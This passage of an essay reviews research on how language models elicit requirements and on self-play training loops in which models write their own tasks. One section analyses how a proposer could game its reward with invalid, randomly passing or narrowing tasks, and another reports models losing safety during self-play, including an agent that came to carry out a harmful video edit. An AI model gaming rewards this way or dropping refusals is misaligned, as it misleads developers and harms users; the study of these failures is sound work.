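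Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021), in *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 IT companies in Sweden and heard about most of these problems. Ten said that customers and other stakeholders had trouble understanding or expressing what they needed. On one project, which moved an old system to a new platform, nobody knew how the old system worked, and the customer discovered what to change only when tests of the new one went wrong. On another, people took certain features for granted and never mentioned them, so some requirements were still missing at the end.

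Only two of the practitioners said that end users had taken part directly. Most relied on the customer who had ordered the system, and some on a marketing department. One pointed out that his system was for the entire population of Sweden. Half of the companies mainly develop products for a market rather than for one customer, so direct contact with users may be more common elsewhere.

Developers with good access to users can still miss things that users haven't said. DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, was replacing its surveyors' software. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then tested the new software with them every two or three months. For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues interviewed developers and surveyors and spent more than 80 hours watching surveyors work. They found several things that the workshop and tests had not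 revealed.

One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding a ship to check every light certified for use near explosive gases. He credited a "gut feeling" that he said people could learn only through years of experience. The researchers noticed that surveyors picked up clues such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a stressed crew.

In interviews, the surveyors also made their work sound simpler and more orderly than it was. They often had to record faults during short, unpredictable breaks, and the existing software required so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. They hadn't described this to the developers because they weren't fully aware of it themselves. The developers knew they were missing something and had asked to visit a ship, but in the meantime they filled some gaps with their own logic.

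This case comes from one company with unusually skilled users, and a request to remove duplicate records involves much less hidden skill. But the developers learned some of what they needed only when somebody watched, and that limit on interviews would apply to any interviewer, human or not.

An analyst's knowledge of the field also affects how they communicate with customers and understand customers' needs, according to a study by Hadar and others that Palomares and colleagues cite. An analyst who has worked for lenders would know to ask about audit trails. But an expert may not ask a question when the answer seems obvious, which is how the engineers missed the other readings of the pump rule. Models could have both the advantage and the problem to an unusual degree, because their training text covers more trades than any analyst knows. This gives them many questions to ask, but also a plausible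 answer to nearly all of them.

### Models as interviewers

*ReqElicitGym*, released in February 2026, tests how well models conduct such interviews. It contains 101 website projects, such as a site for searching stocks and generating reports. Each project began as a fairly complete description. Three doctoral students rewrote it as a full list of requirements, and then wrote a short request that kept the main purpose but left out details that an analyst would normally ask about. The difference between the two gave 632 implicit requirements, which fall into three types:

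- interaction, such as how a user searches
- content, such as which fields a report shows
- style, such as colours and layout

The model being tested sees only the short request. It may ask one question at a time, for up to 20 turns, and can stop whenever it likes. A second model plays the user. It has the list of implicit requirements and reveals one only when a question is relevant to it. A third model keeps count. These are the shares that seven models found when they asked questions without first writing out their reasoning:

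| Interviewing model | Average turns | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

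Stopping too early can't be the only reason for the low scores, because GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns and still found only 13% of the implicit requirements. When the models reasoned in writing before each question, they reached useful questions sooner but did not reliably find more requirements, and DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 32% to 19%. On average, the models found 27% of the implicit requirements for dashboards but only 5% for online shops.

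The simulated user may have made the task somewhat harder than a real interview, because it never volunteers anything. To check this, the researchers replayed the questions from 33 interviews with real people. The simulated user held back a requirement in 13% of the cases where it should have disclosed one. That rate is too low to explain why models missed at least two-thirds of the requirements.

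The result for style is striking because a question about colours or layout should have been enough to bring out many of these preferences, which had been in the original descriptions. The models evidently didn't ask. A simple checklist might fix much of this failure to cover a standard topic, and the researchers suggest giving interviewers a structured list of topics to work through. *ReqElicitGym* therefore tests whether models ask about ordinary gaps, not whether they would discover something that nobody had written down, like the surveyors' problem with short breaks. The models it tested are also no longer the newest.

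A later benchmark uses stronger models and requirements from paying clients. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, published in October, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra went through the real conversations between clients and freelancers and extracted the requirements that mattered, including some that the clients had only implied. People with experience in the industry then checked the tasks. The evaluation has four stages:

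1. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and some project files.
2. It questions a simulated client, which has the complete requirements, for as long as it wants. A supervising model checks each reply before the agent sees it.
3. The agent builds the software without further help, and tests check the result.
4. A separate copy of the agent, with the same conversation but no access to the finished software, answers questions about what the client wanted.

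The fourth stage distinguishes an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but wrote faulty code. Across nine models, the share of tasks that passed every test ranged from 39% to 67%, with GPT-6 Astra highest. Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models with no client and with the complete requirements:

| Model and information | Requirements met, average per task | Tasks that passed every test |
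|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no client | 37.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after questioning the client | 82.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, complete requirements | 93.2% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, no client | 36.0% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, after questioning the client | 77.8% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, complete requirements | 91.1% | 71% |

Models clearly do better when they can question the client. Without a client, they met more than a third of the requirements, some of which they could infer from the request or the files, but they almost never delivered everything the client needed. They passed more tasks when given the complete requirements, and questioning the client achieved 62% of that gain for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

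By the time the agent stopped asking questions, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. A requirement counts as fully disclosed only if every important part of it came out. The agents met far more requirements than that, so they probably worked out many of the rest from the files, partial answers and general knowledge. Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement, agents described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases.

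Some of these results support the view that models can supply missing intent, since current models clearly can question a client and use the answers. But the client in *SWE-Clar* is easier to interview than a real one because it has all its requirements from the start. In the original conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients added to their first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, and clients may have thought of some of them only after seeing part of the work. Where clients changed their minds, the benchmark keeps only the final version.

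When Li and colleagues let two agents ask further questions while coding, the agents did much worse, perhaps because they confused earlier assumptions with later answers. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26% of tasks instead of 49%. Yet in human projects, people often rely on this kind of mid-course correction to learn what a customer wants.

*SWE-Clar* also leaves out design work that is hard to judge objectively, so it can't show whether newer models have become better at asking about style. Its requirements come from real clients, but they include only what those clients said or implied to a freelancer. If the lender's manager had commissioned her program on Upwork and never mentioned the audit trail, the simulated client would have no information about it.

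### When the documents don't contain the answer

Often a model can't question anyone and has only the notes from earlier meetings. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind at Fincons Group, an IT consulting company. The researchers gave three models the two presentations and the collection of meeting minutes that the company's analysts had used for one part of a system for managing digital media rights. Each model summarised this material and then wrote user stories, which are short requirements that state who wants something, what they want and why.

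The analysts had written 19 user stories for the same part of the system. All three models missed at least three of the same stories. Pasquale and colleagues attribute these omissions to the source documents, which contained little or no information on those points. The analysts had filled the gaps with their own knowledge of the project, which they had not written down.

The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which are now old, and newer ones would probably infer more. The method may also have hidden some good guesses, because the researchers ran each model 30 times and kept only the user stories that came up most often. The summaries could have lost details too. But a better model would still need some basis for an inference. It might guess from general knowledge that users of a rights system want a warning before a licence expires, though it couldn't guess what one client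 told an analyst in a private conversation.

Pasquale and colleagues suggest using models during the original meetings to take fuller notes and point out where the participants seem to rely on something unstated. The participants would still be there to answer. The model that found useful ideas at eSentire read full interview transcripts, which contain much more information than a set of slides.

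### Do people write down what they leave unsaid?

A model that can't ask has to rely on its training text. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* contains an argument that this text is a poor source for unspoken needs:

1. People seldom express their tacit knowledge, so web pages, recordings and videos are unlikely to contain much of it.
2. Models answer questions less accurately when their training text includes fewer relevant documents.
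3. They are therefore likely to do badly on questions about tacit knowledge.

The review adds that models are more likely to invent things about rare topics, and that people tend to trust fluent text even when it is wrong. A model might therefore produce a convincing but wrong list of a manager's unstated needs. The second point draws on research into factual questions, and no study in the review directly tested the conclusion on tacit requirements.

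The first step is the easiest to dispute. Lee (2025), in *The gaps between the processes*, notes that people pick up tacit knowledge from conversations, conferences and books, so somebody must be expressing it. He calls knowledge tacit when people rely on it in a particular situation without saying so. Zappavigna (2007), in *Eliciting Tacit Knowledge with a Grammar-Targeted Interview Method*, goes further, arguing that people reveal what they know through the grammar of their speech, even when they think they can't explain it.

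People also write about unmet needs after something goes wrong. A customer who never told anyone she expected a backup may say so in an angry review after losing her data. The GenAI review describes app reviews as delayed accounts of what users needed, and says that GPT-3's training text contained large amounts of fiction and non-fiction about human emotions and motives. A model could learn from a novel that a clerk who has made an expensive mistake may want to hide it, which is relevant to designing an audit trail.

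This reply works well for needs that many people share. Other people have written complaints about nearly every common kind of software failure, so a model has evidence about speed and backups even though the manager didn't mention them. Statutes and court cases cover her legal duties.

Learning from public text works less well for facts about one office. No novel or product review mentions that a lender's Spanish branch enters surnames in a different order, or that its old database kept its own log. A model can get this information only from the people concerned or from their records. More public training text would make the model's guesses more plausible, but wouldn't show which guess was true.

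Skills that people can't describe are an intermediate case. The surveyors had trouble telling the developers how they read a ship's condition. Sporsem and colleagues watched them and published an account, from which a model could learn that fresh paint is one of the clues. Training text can therefore contain tacit knowledge, but in this case somebody first had to go on board to observe it. The account also includes only what the observers noticed, which isn't enough to make anyone a surveyor.

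So the argument about training text is too broad. Models will struggle with local facts and unrecorded skills, as it implies, but not with every need that a particular customer leaves unsaid.

### Interviewing a simulated customer

A self-generated curriculum has no real customers, but a developer could add simulated ones. Before writing a test for "remove duplicate customer records", the proposer could send questions to another copy of the model playing the sales manager. One question might be which Ana Ruiz record to keep, and the reply might be the newest one.

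That answer sounds like information about an office, but there is no office. The reply comes from the same training as the proposer's own guess. Let H stand for what real people want, M for the model's parameters and prompts, and T for the transcript of the interview. If both roles use only M and some random numbers, then

I(H; T | M) = 0

The left side, a standard quantity from information theory, measures how much someone who already knows everything in the model would learn about real people's wishes from the transcript. It is zero however long the interview lasts, because nothing in the transcript comes from those people.

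The interview could still improve the task, because models often fail to use what they have learned. In the rubric experiment described earlier, judging models could apply many of the experts' criteria but hadn't proposed them. Similarly, a model asked to answer as an auditor might mention the deletion log that it left out when told only to write a test. This would add knowledge the model already had to the specification, but it couldn't correct the model's mistaken beliefs about customers or reveal a need that was absent from its training.

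It could also make a guess look like a fact. Suppose that 60% of real managers want to keep the newest record and the rest want to merge the two, but the simulated manager says "newest" 95% of the time. Each task would be consistent, because its test would match what the simulated manager had said. But over thousands of tasks, the solver would learn that it hardly ever needs to ask. It would then delete useful data for many of the real managers who wanted a merge.

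*ReqElicitGym* and *SWE-Clar* avoid this problem because their simulated users pass on a list of wishes from outside the interview instead of making up their own. Annotators took the list from existing project descriptions in *ReqElicitGym*, and GPT-6 Astra took it from real clients' conversations in *SWE-Clar*. A simulated client can still get things wrong even with a complete list. The supervising model in *SWE-Clar* sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those drafts contained errors.

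Such lists could be useful for training as well as testing. *ReqElicitGym* proposes rewarding interviewers for how many requirements they uncover and how quickly. A model could learn to ask better questions this way even if every customer were fictional, just as medical students practise on actors. But it would learn to ask about the topics on the lists. If a model that rarely thought of style wrote the lists, a question about colours would rarely earn a reward, and training could make the existing blind spot worse.

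The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes another way simulated users could teach the wrong habit. Many training tasks have no user to consult, and the essay says those that do are probably inconsistent about when the model should consult the user. A model might then learn that the only reliable way to earn reward is to keep working on the task, whatever happens. The essay calls this speculative and offers no direct evidence for it. If it is right, a solver could lose the habit of asking even when it knows what to ask.

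To learn something new about people, the loop needs a source the model didn't write. This could be complaints from real users, recordings of people at work, conversations like those on Upwork, or people's reactions to a proposed test. DeepSeek's newer pipeline already uses some such material, but it comes from the company's own staff and partners, who may not want the same things as a sales manager at a small lender.

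## Do self-written tasks get worse as training goes on?

Even if a training loop learns nothing new about people, the tasks it writes might stay as good as its first ones. That depends on which tasks earn the most reward once the proposer becomes good at earning it. In an appendix to their work on self-play with software bugs, Wei and colleagues explain how a capable proposer could earn the highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing.

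### The proposer's best strategies

Their injector earns more for harder bugs but gets −0.8 when every repair fails. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With eight independent attempts, the injector's average reward is

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

Without a penalty for bugs that no attempt fixes, the injector's average reward would be 1 − 1.8p. The last term accounts for that penalty. All eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the injector then gets −0.8 instead of 1, a difference of 1.8.

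R(p) is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when 8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, so p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues give the optimum as around 0.2, but the curve is fairly flat there:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Injector's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 40% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 50% | under 1% | 0.09 |

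The size of the penalty doesn't affect the optimal solve rate, so the rate is the same for *Absolute Zero*, whose formula sets the penalty to zero. The optimal rate falls from 37% with four attempts to about 6% with 64, because more attempts make a hard task less likely to seem impossible.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the solver learns, so useless tasks can earn as much as useful ones. For example, a test could hold the solve rate at about 26% by accepting roughly a quarter of all repairs at random. If two of the eight attempts pass, the group-average method gives each passing attempt a push of +0.75 and each failing attempt a push of −0.25, although the passing attempts are no better. Requiring tests to be repeatable blocks the simplest version of this, but the result could still depend on some irrelevant detail of the answer.

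A proposer that can't change the tests could still make the program fail at random and obscure the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the cause. The solver's best response would then be to leave the code alone.

A less powerful proposer could control the difficulty by varying only one thing, as in the earlier example of ever longer multiplications. Wei and colleagues also describe chains of moderately hard tasks that the solver has to complete in a row. If it completes each task 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 26%. Once practice raises the 80% to 90%, the proposer needs a chain of about 13 to keep the solve rate roughly the same, and at 95% it needs about 26. The solver becomes more reliable at these tasks but never practises anything else.

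In chess, one player can gain only at the other's expense, so long self-play should make both stronger. A proposer and a solver aren't opposed in this way, and the proposer can reach its best reward and stay there.

So far this is an argument about what a proposer could do. Wei and colleagues trained for only 150 steps, and feedback about the solve rate hardly improved the results. They add that even a superintelligent proposer might not find these strategies if it were unaware of its own situation.

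They also call long self-play without human language or contact "unpromising", at least for a model meant to communicate well with people. They illustrate the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. In theory, the second player should accept any positive amount, but people often refuse unfair offers. Two copies of a model that practised only with each other could become good at the game without learning to play it with people.

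Wei and colleagues recommend three precautions: varied real material, contact with human writing, and a proposer that stays close to its original instructions. The last is the hardest to follow. It requires the developer to keep the proposer from maximising its reward and to stop self-play before the proposer settles on one kind of task. The developer therefore needs a way to tell when the tasks have started to get worse.

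### Three kinds of worsening

Tasks can get worse in at least three ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others:

| Kind | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tasks | "Remove all duplicate customers without deleting any rows" | A careful attempt to solve the task |
| Narrow tasks | Removing duplicates again and again, from ever wider tables | Comparing tasks with one another |
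| Valid tasks that nobody wants | "Delete every customer whose phone number is divisible by 17" | Asking people, or comparing the tasks with real requests |

Researchers have measured the first two directly in *R-Zero*, where the solver's own votes supply the answers. The evidence for the third is indirect.

### Invalid questions

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran *R-Zero* on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and sampled 200 of the proposer's questions from each round. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, tried to solve each question and judged whether it was valid. This standard of validity was stricter than the one defined earlier because it also required a single answer that could be marked, so ambiguous questions counted as invalid.

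The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. *R-Zero*'s filter keeps questions with a moderate level of agreement among the solver's answers. This lowered the valid share further, because an invalid question can divide the solver's answers just as a hard one can. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, 27.64% were valid. These figures imply an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

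With 200 questions per round, chance can't explain a fall of 37 points. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, may explain a little of it, because questions it couldn't judge reliably counted as invalid, and some later questions may have been too hard for it rather than faulty. The decline was also not steady, and the share of valid questions was back up to 49.0% in the tenth round.

To see what was wrong with the questions, Li and colleagues collected 1,317 invalid ones from the solver's training data over the five rounds:

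| Fault | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.5% |

More than a third of the faults were ambiguity or missing information, which a requirements analyst would recognise. Contradictions and questions without solutions were more common. In Ericsson's problem reports, missing requirements dominated instead, possibly partly because a customer's needs come from a real situation, which can't contradict itself, whereas a proposer makes up all the conditions of a puzzle.

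Li and colleagues then tested whether the invalid questions harmed the solver. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each of two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The original set also contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired for the second set, keeping their subject and changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two models performed about equally well early in training, but their scores later diverged. The final average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the originals. The untrained model had scored 46.17, so training on the original set raised the average by only 0.37 points.

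This is good evidence that invalid questions do harm, although a stronger model wrote the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways.

The answers also got worse. Li and colleagues took the valid questions from each round and compared the solver's most common answer with one that GPT-5.6-Sol had worked out and verified. By the tenth round of *R-Zero*, the most common answer was right for only 2.06% of these questions. The solver's benchmark average peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, well below where it started.

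These results apply most directly to systems that rely on votes. In the deduction tasks of *Absolute Zero*, Python computes the answer, so every question has one. But the tendency to write invalid tasks is probably not limited to *R-Zero*. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a proposer rewarded only for medium difficulty frequently learns to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and it withholds the reward from any task that fails a quality check.

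### The same question in other words

The questions also became less varied. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 questions from the filtered fifth-round data by their mathematical structure, ignoring differences in wording and numbers. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample. In a separate analysis of the training data, the share of the five largest types rose from 17.0% in the first round to 69.0% in the fifth.

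*R-Zero* penalizes repetition, but it groups questions by their wording, which split the largest type into 22 groups. Splitting a type this way weakens the penalty. If one type made up 30% of a batch, each of its questions would lose 0.3 from its reward if they were all in one group, but less than 0.014 if they were split into 22 equal groups.

This looks like the narrowing that Wei and colleagues predicted. It doesn't show that the proposer was using one type of question to adjust difficulty, though, because Li and colleagues didn't examine how difficulty changed within each type.

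In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a way to detect when a loop has stopped producing new material. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers and measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. They call this difference the learnable information gain. A value near zero means the new round contains little that the previous one didn't.

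Wang and colleagues ran *R-Zero* for 15 rounds on the same base model. The gain reached zero in the third round, accuracy peaked in the fourth, and a clear decline began in the ninth. Four common warning signs, including the variety of the model's wording, fluctuated throughout without indicating a problem. The researchers therefore stop training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

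This measure could help decide when to stop, but it responds to any new text. A proposer that kept inventing new kinds of invalid tasks would score well, so the measure can supplement a validity check but not replace one.

### Teaching the solver to reject bad questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, deals with both faults. Before self-play starts, the solver trains on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled valid or invalid. It earns 1 for a correct answer or for rejecting an invalid question, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid one. Each round then proceeds as follows:

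1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver examines each one nine times. If more than half of its responses call the question invalid, the proposer gets a negative reward.
2. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. If any of them is of the same type, the proposer gets nothing.
3. For the remaining questions, the proposer earns the most when half of the solver's answers agree, as in *R-Zero*.
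4. The updated proposer writes a new set of questions. The solver trains on those that pass the validity check and the usual agreement filter, along with some of the original labelled questions so that it doesn't forget how to reject.

The comparison in step 2 takes little compute but is strict. If a fraction q of the batch is the same type as a given question, that question passes with a probability of about (1 − q)⁸. This is 43% for a type that makes up 10% of the batch and 6% for one that makes up 30%.

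Over ten rounds, R-Quest avoided the collapse:

| Measure, on Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions, round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49.0% | between 94.5% and 97.5% |
| Share of the five largest types, round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Correct majority answers on valid questions, round 10 | 2.06% | 54.69% |
| Mathematics average, round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |

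Without the validity check, performance collapsed in the later rounds. Without the comparison, it declined only mildly and stayed above the base model's. Requiring each question to differ from 16 others instead of eight made the question types more varied, but the solver learned less. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which are useful practice.

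R-Quest needs labels from a stronger model before self-play begins, though it needs no stronger model afterward. A developer training the strongest model available would have no such model to use. GPT-5.6-Sol both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the high share of valid questions partly reflects how well the solver learned GPT-5.6-Sol's standards. This problem doesn't affect the benchmark scores.

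The solver also still made many errors in judging whether questions were valid. After ten rounds, it rejected 86.36% of the invalid questions in a separate test set. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%, so it must also have rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Rejecting valid questions does little harm when the proposer can write more, unless the solver tends to reject one particular kind.

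In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a version without a stronger teacher. One small model serves as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores each question for clarity and solvability, and the system stores only questions that score at least 0.7 out of 1. The model kept improving for more than 250 steps. Across 22 benchmarks, the best version averaged 59.87, up from 55.33 before training. Without the filter, the average was 56.15, so most of the gain disappeared.

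A model can therefore recognise some of its own bad questions without outside labels. But this version started with 967 questions from existing datasets, which may also have kept the proposer's questions from getting worse. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the share of valid questions over time, so their results show that filtering helps but not how much it prevents decline.

### When the solver declines on good tasks

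A falling benchmark score doesn't prove that the tasks got worse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models on a fixed collection of competitive programming problems, with no proposer. In one run, the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random starting points showed the same rise and fall. Lin attributes the collapse to too much training on the same reward, which narrows the model's behaviour until it loses more general skills.

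Lin mainly used a simpler training method than *R-Zero*'s. Switching to group-average training kept later scores higher, but each stretch of training still ended about 17 points below its peak. So some of *R-Zero*'s decline could have happened even with perfect questions.

Two of Li and colleagues' results suggest that question quality nevertheless mattered. Repairing the invalid questions improved the solver when the rest of the training was the same. R-Quest also trained for ten rounds with group-average updates and ended with its highest score. But the repairs made a difference of only 3.37 points, while *R-Zero* fell 14.5 points from its peak, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that fall came from invalid questions. The unrepaired set was also about 60% valid, much better than the questions *R-Zero*'s solver was receiving by the fifth round.

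### Valid tasks that nobody wants

The closest evidence on unwanted tasks comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which examines systems that reward a proposer based only on the solver's success rate. Over time, the proposer starts writing artificially complex problems that are useless for learning, and the solver stops improving. Chen and Li likewise observe that models tend to produce complicated theorems of no fundamental importance.

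However, a task can teach a skill even if nobody wants the result, and a capable solver may learn nothing from a task that somebody does want done. To measure whether people want the tasks, researchers could mix tasks from early and late rounds with real requests and ask people which ones they could imagine requesting. None of the experiments described here did this.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward the proposer for writing useful tasks. It keeps a set of reference problems that represent the skills the developer wants. For each new task, it calculates how training on that task would change the solver's parameters and compares the direction of that change with the direction that would improve the solver on the reference problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two directions agree. A puzzle about phone numbers divisible by 17 would then get little reward unless training on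 it helped the solver with the reference problems.

The method uses one reference set, rather than thousands of individual tasks, to represent what people want, which makes it easier for people to inspect. For coding, *CompassPlay* uses a fixed outside set of problems with known solutions, but a skill missing from that set doesn't affect the reward. The proposer also learned to copy the example on which its reference was based when its prompt included that example, so *CompassPlay* had to add a reward term for novelty.

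### Does conduct drift too?

A model's behaviour can also change in ways that no individual task would suggest. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four models before and after *Absolute Zero* training. The first three columns show how often each model responded safely to harmful requests, and the last shows how often it refused to write malicious code:

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
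|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Meanwhile the models became more capable, so capability benchmarks alone would not have revealed the decline. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 64.8% to 74.4%.

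Models that start out much safer show the same pattern. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) used chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, which at first refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of *Absolute Zero* or another self-training method, they refused about 70% to 75%.

Shao and colleagues looked through the problems and solutions that one model had produced during self-play and found ordinary, harmless coding exercises. Each of these tasks could be valid and faithful, but a curriculum made up only of such tasks never gives the solver a reason to refuse, and refusing a coding exercise earns no reward. This resembles the *SIGMA* experiment in which training on a document without its helpfulness chapter made a model less helpful.

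SEAgent learns to operate a computer by training on increasingly difficult tasks based on its own failures. Before this training, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but afterwards it did so. On a benchmark of risky computer tasks, the share it carried out unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, although it fell in one category, which involved tests meant to block automated programs.

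### Self-written tasks or ordinary forgetting?

The loss of safety may have nothing to do with who wrote the tasks. Earlier research that Shao and colleagues cite found that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. On this view, safety training has a shallow effect, and almost any later training focused on other skills weakens it.

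One of Shao and colleagues' own experiments fits this explanation. They collected the problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had solved correctly during self-play and trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the solutions. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas self-play had lowered it only to 63.5%. The damage therefore doesn't require a contest between proposer and solver. They suggest that the pressure to improve at the task might be a main cause.

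But both models learned from self-written tasks, so the experiment can't show whether human-written ones would have done the same. A proper control would start with three copies of one model and train them by the same method for the same number of steps:

| Copy | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A | Tasks that the model writes as it trains |
| B | Tasks saved from another model's self-play |
| C | Human-written tasks on similar subjects, with similar lengths and solve rates |

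If all three copies became less safe by about the same amount, ordinary forgetting would be enough to explain the decline. If A and B declined more than C, the cause would be something about self-written tasks, such as their narrowness. If only A declined more, the likely cause would be the loop, in which the model also trains as a proposer and the tasks change along with it.

The remedy depends on whether the decline comes from forgetting or from the self-play loop itself. If the cause is forgetting, developers could add safety examples during or after self-play, as they would with any other training. Shao and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B after self-play, using 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The HarmBench score recovered from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% at the start. They describe this as a partial repair, but the remaining gap is only five of HarmBench's 400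 requests and could be due to chance. If the loop itself were the cause, one round of repair might not last, because further self-play would start the decline again.

A first test could compare Wei and colleagues' self-play model with the model they trained on human-written problem reports. They compared the two only on coding benchmarks, but anyone with access to both could also run the safety tests.

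## Can a specification be checked against what people meant?

R-Quest's solver learned to reject questions without an answer, but a question can have an answer and still ask for the wrong thing. To catch that fault, someone has to compare the specification with what people meant. Lahiri points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, so researchers measuring thousands of specifications need a substitute. They use experts' reference specifications, sets of tests, or programs they believe to be correct, any of which can be wrong.

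### Too weak and too strong

As before, Y is the set of programs that satisfy a specification, and W is the set that people would want. The specification is too weak if some programs in Y are outside W (Y ⊄ W), too strong if some programs in W are outside Y (W ⊄ Y), and faithful if Y = W.

Papers on formal specifications use conflicting names for these properties. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, call a specification "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strong. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round:

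| Property | Name in *VerusEval* | Name in Lahiri's article |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts no wrong solution (not too weak) | Soundness | Completeness |
| Rejects no right solution (not too strong) | Completeness | Soundness |

*VerusEval* calls a specification sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, just as a sound verifier accepts only acceptable programs. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never raises a false alarm. Both usages make sense, but "most of the specifications were sound" can mean opposite things in two papers.

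*VerusEval* applies the idea to contracts for Rust programs. A contract has a precondition P, which says what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which says what must be true of the output. Wang and colleagues compare these with the precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀ of a reference contract. The proof checker Verus tries to prove four implications:

| Implication | What a failed proof suggests |
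|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The contract leaves out inputs that the program should handle |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | The contract allows outputs that the reference forbids |
| P ⇒ P₀ | The contract covers inputs that the reference leaves out |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The contract forbids outputs that the reference allows |

The contract is not too weak if the first two hold, and not too strong if the last two hold. The first is a test for weakness, even though leaving out inputs sounds strict, because the program can do anything with inputs the contract doesn't cover. For example, if the contract for the customer-records program covered only input tables without duplicates, a program that returned every table unchanged would satisfy it.

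In one of the paper's examples, a function receives a collection of lists and returns the shortest. Given [1, 2] and [3], it should return [3]. A model wrote a contract that requires the result to have the minimum length, which is one here, but doesn't require it to belong to the collection, so the contract also allows [9]. The two preconditions are the same, so the first and third implications hold. The fourth also holds, because every output that satisfies the reference has the minimum length. Only Q ⇒ Q₀ fails, with [9] as the counterexample, so the contract is too weak but not too strong. Verus had accepted the program with this contract because the program does return a list of minimum length.

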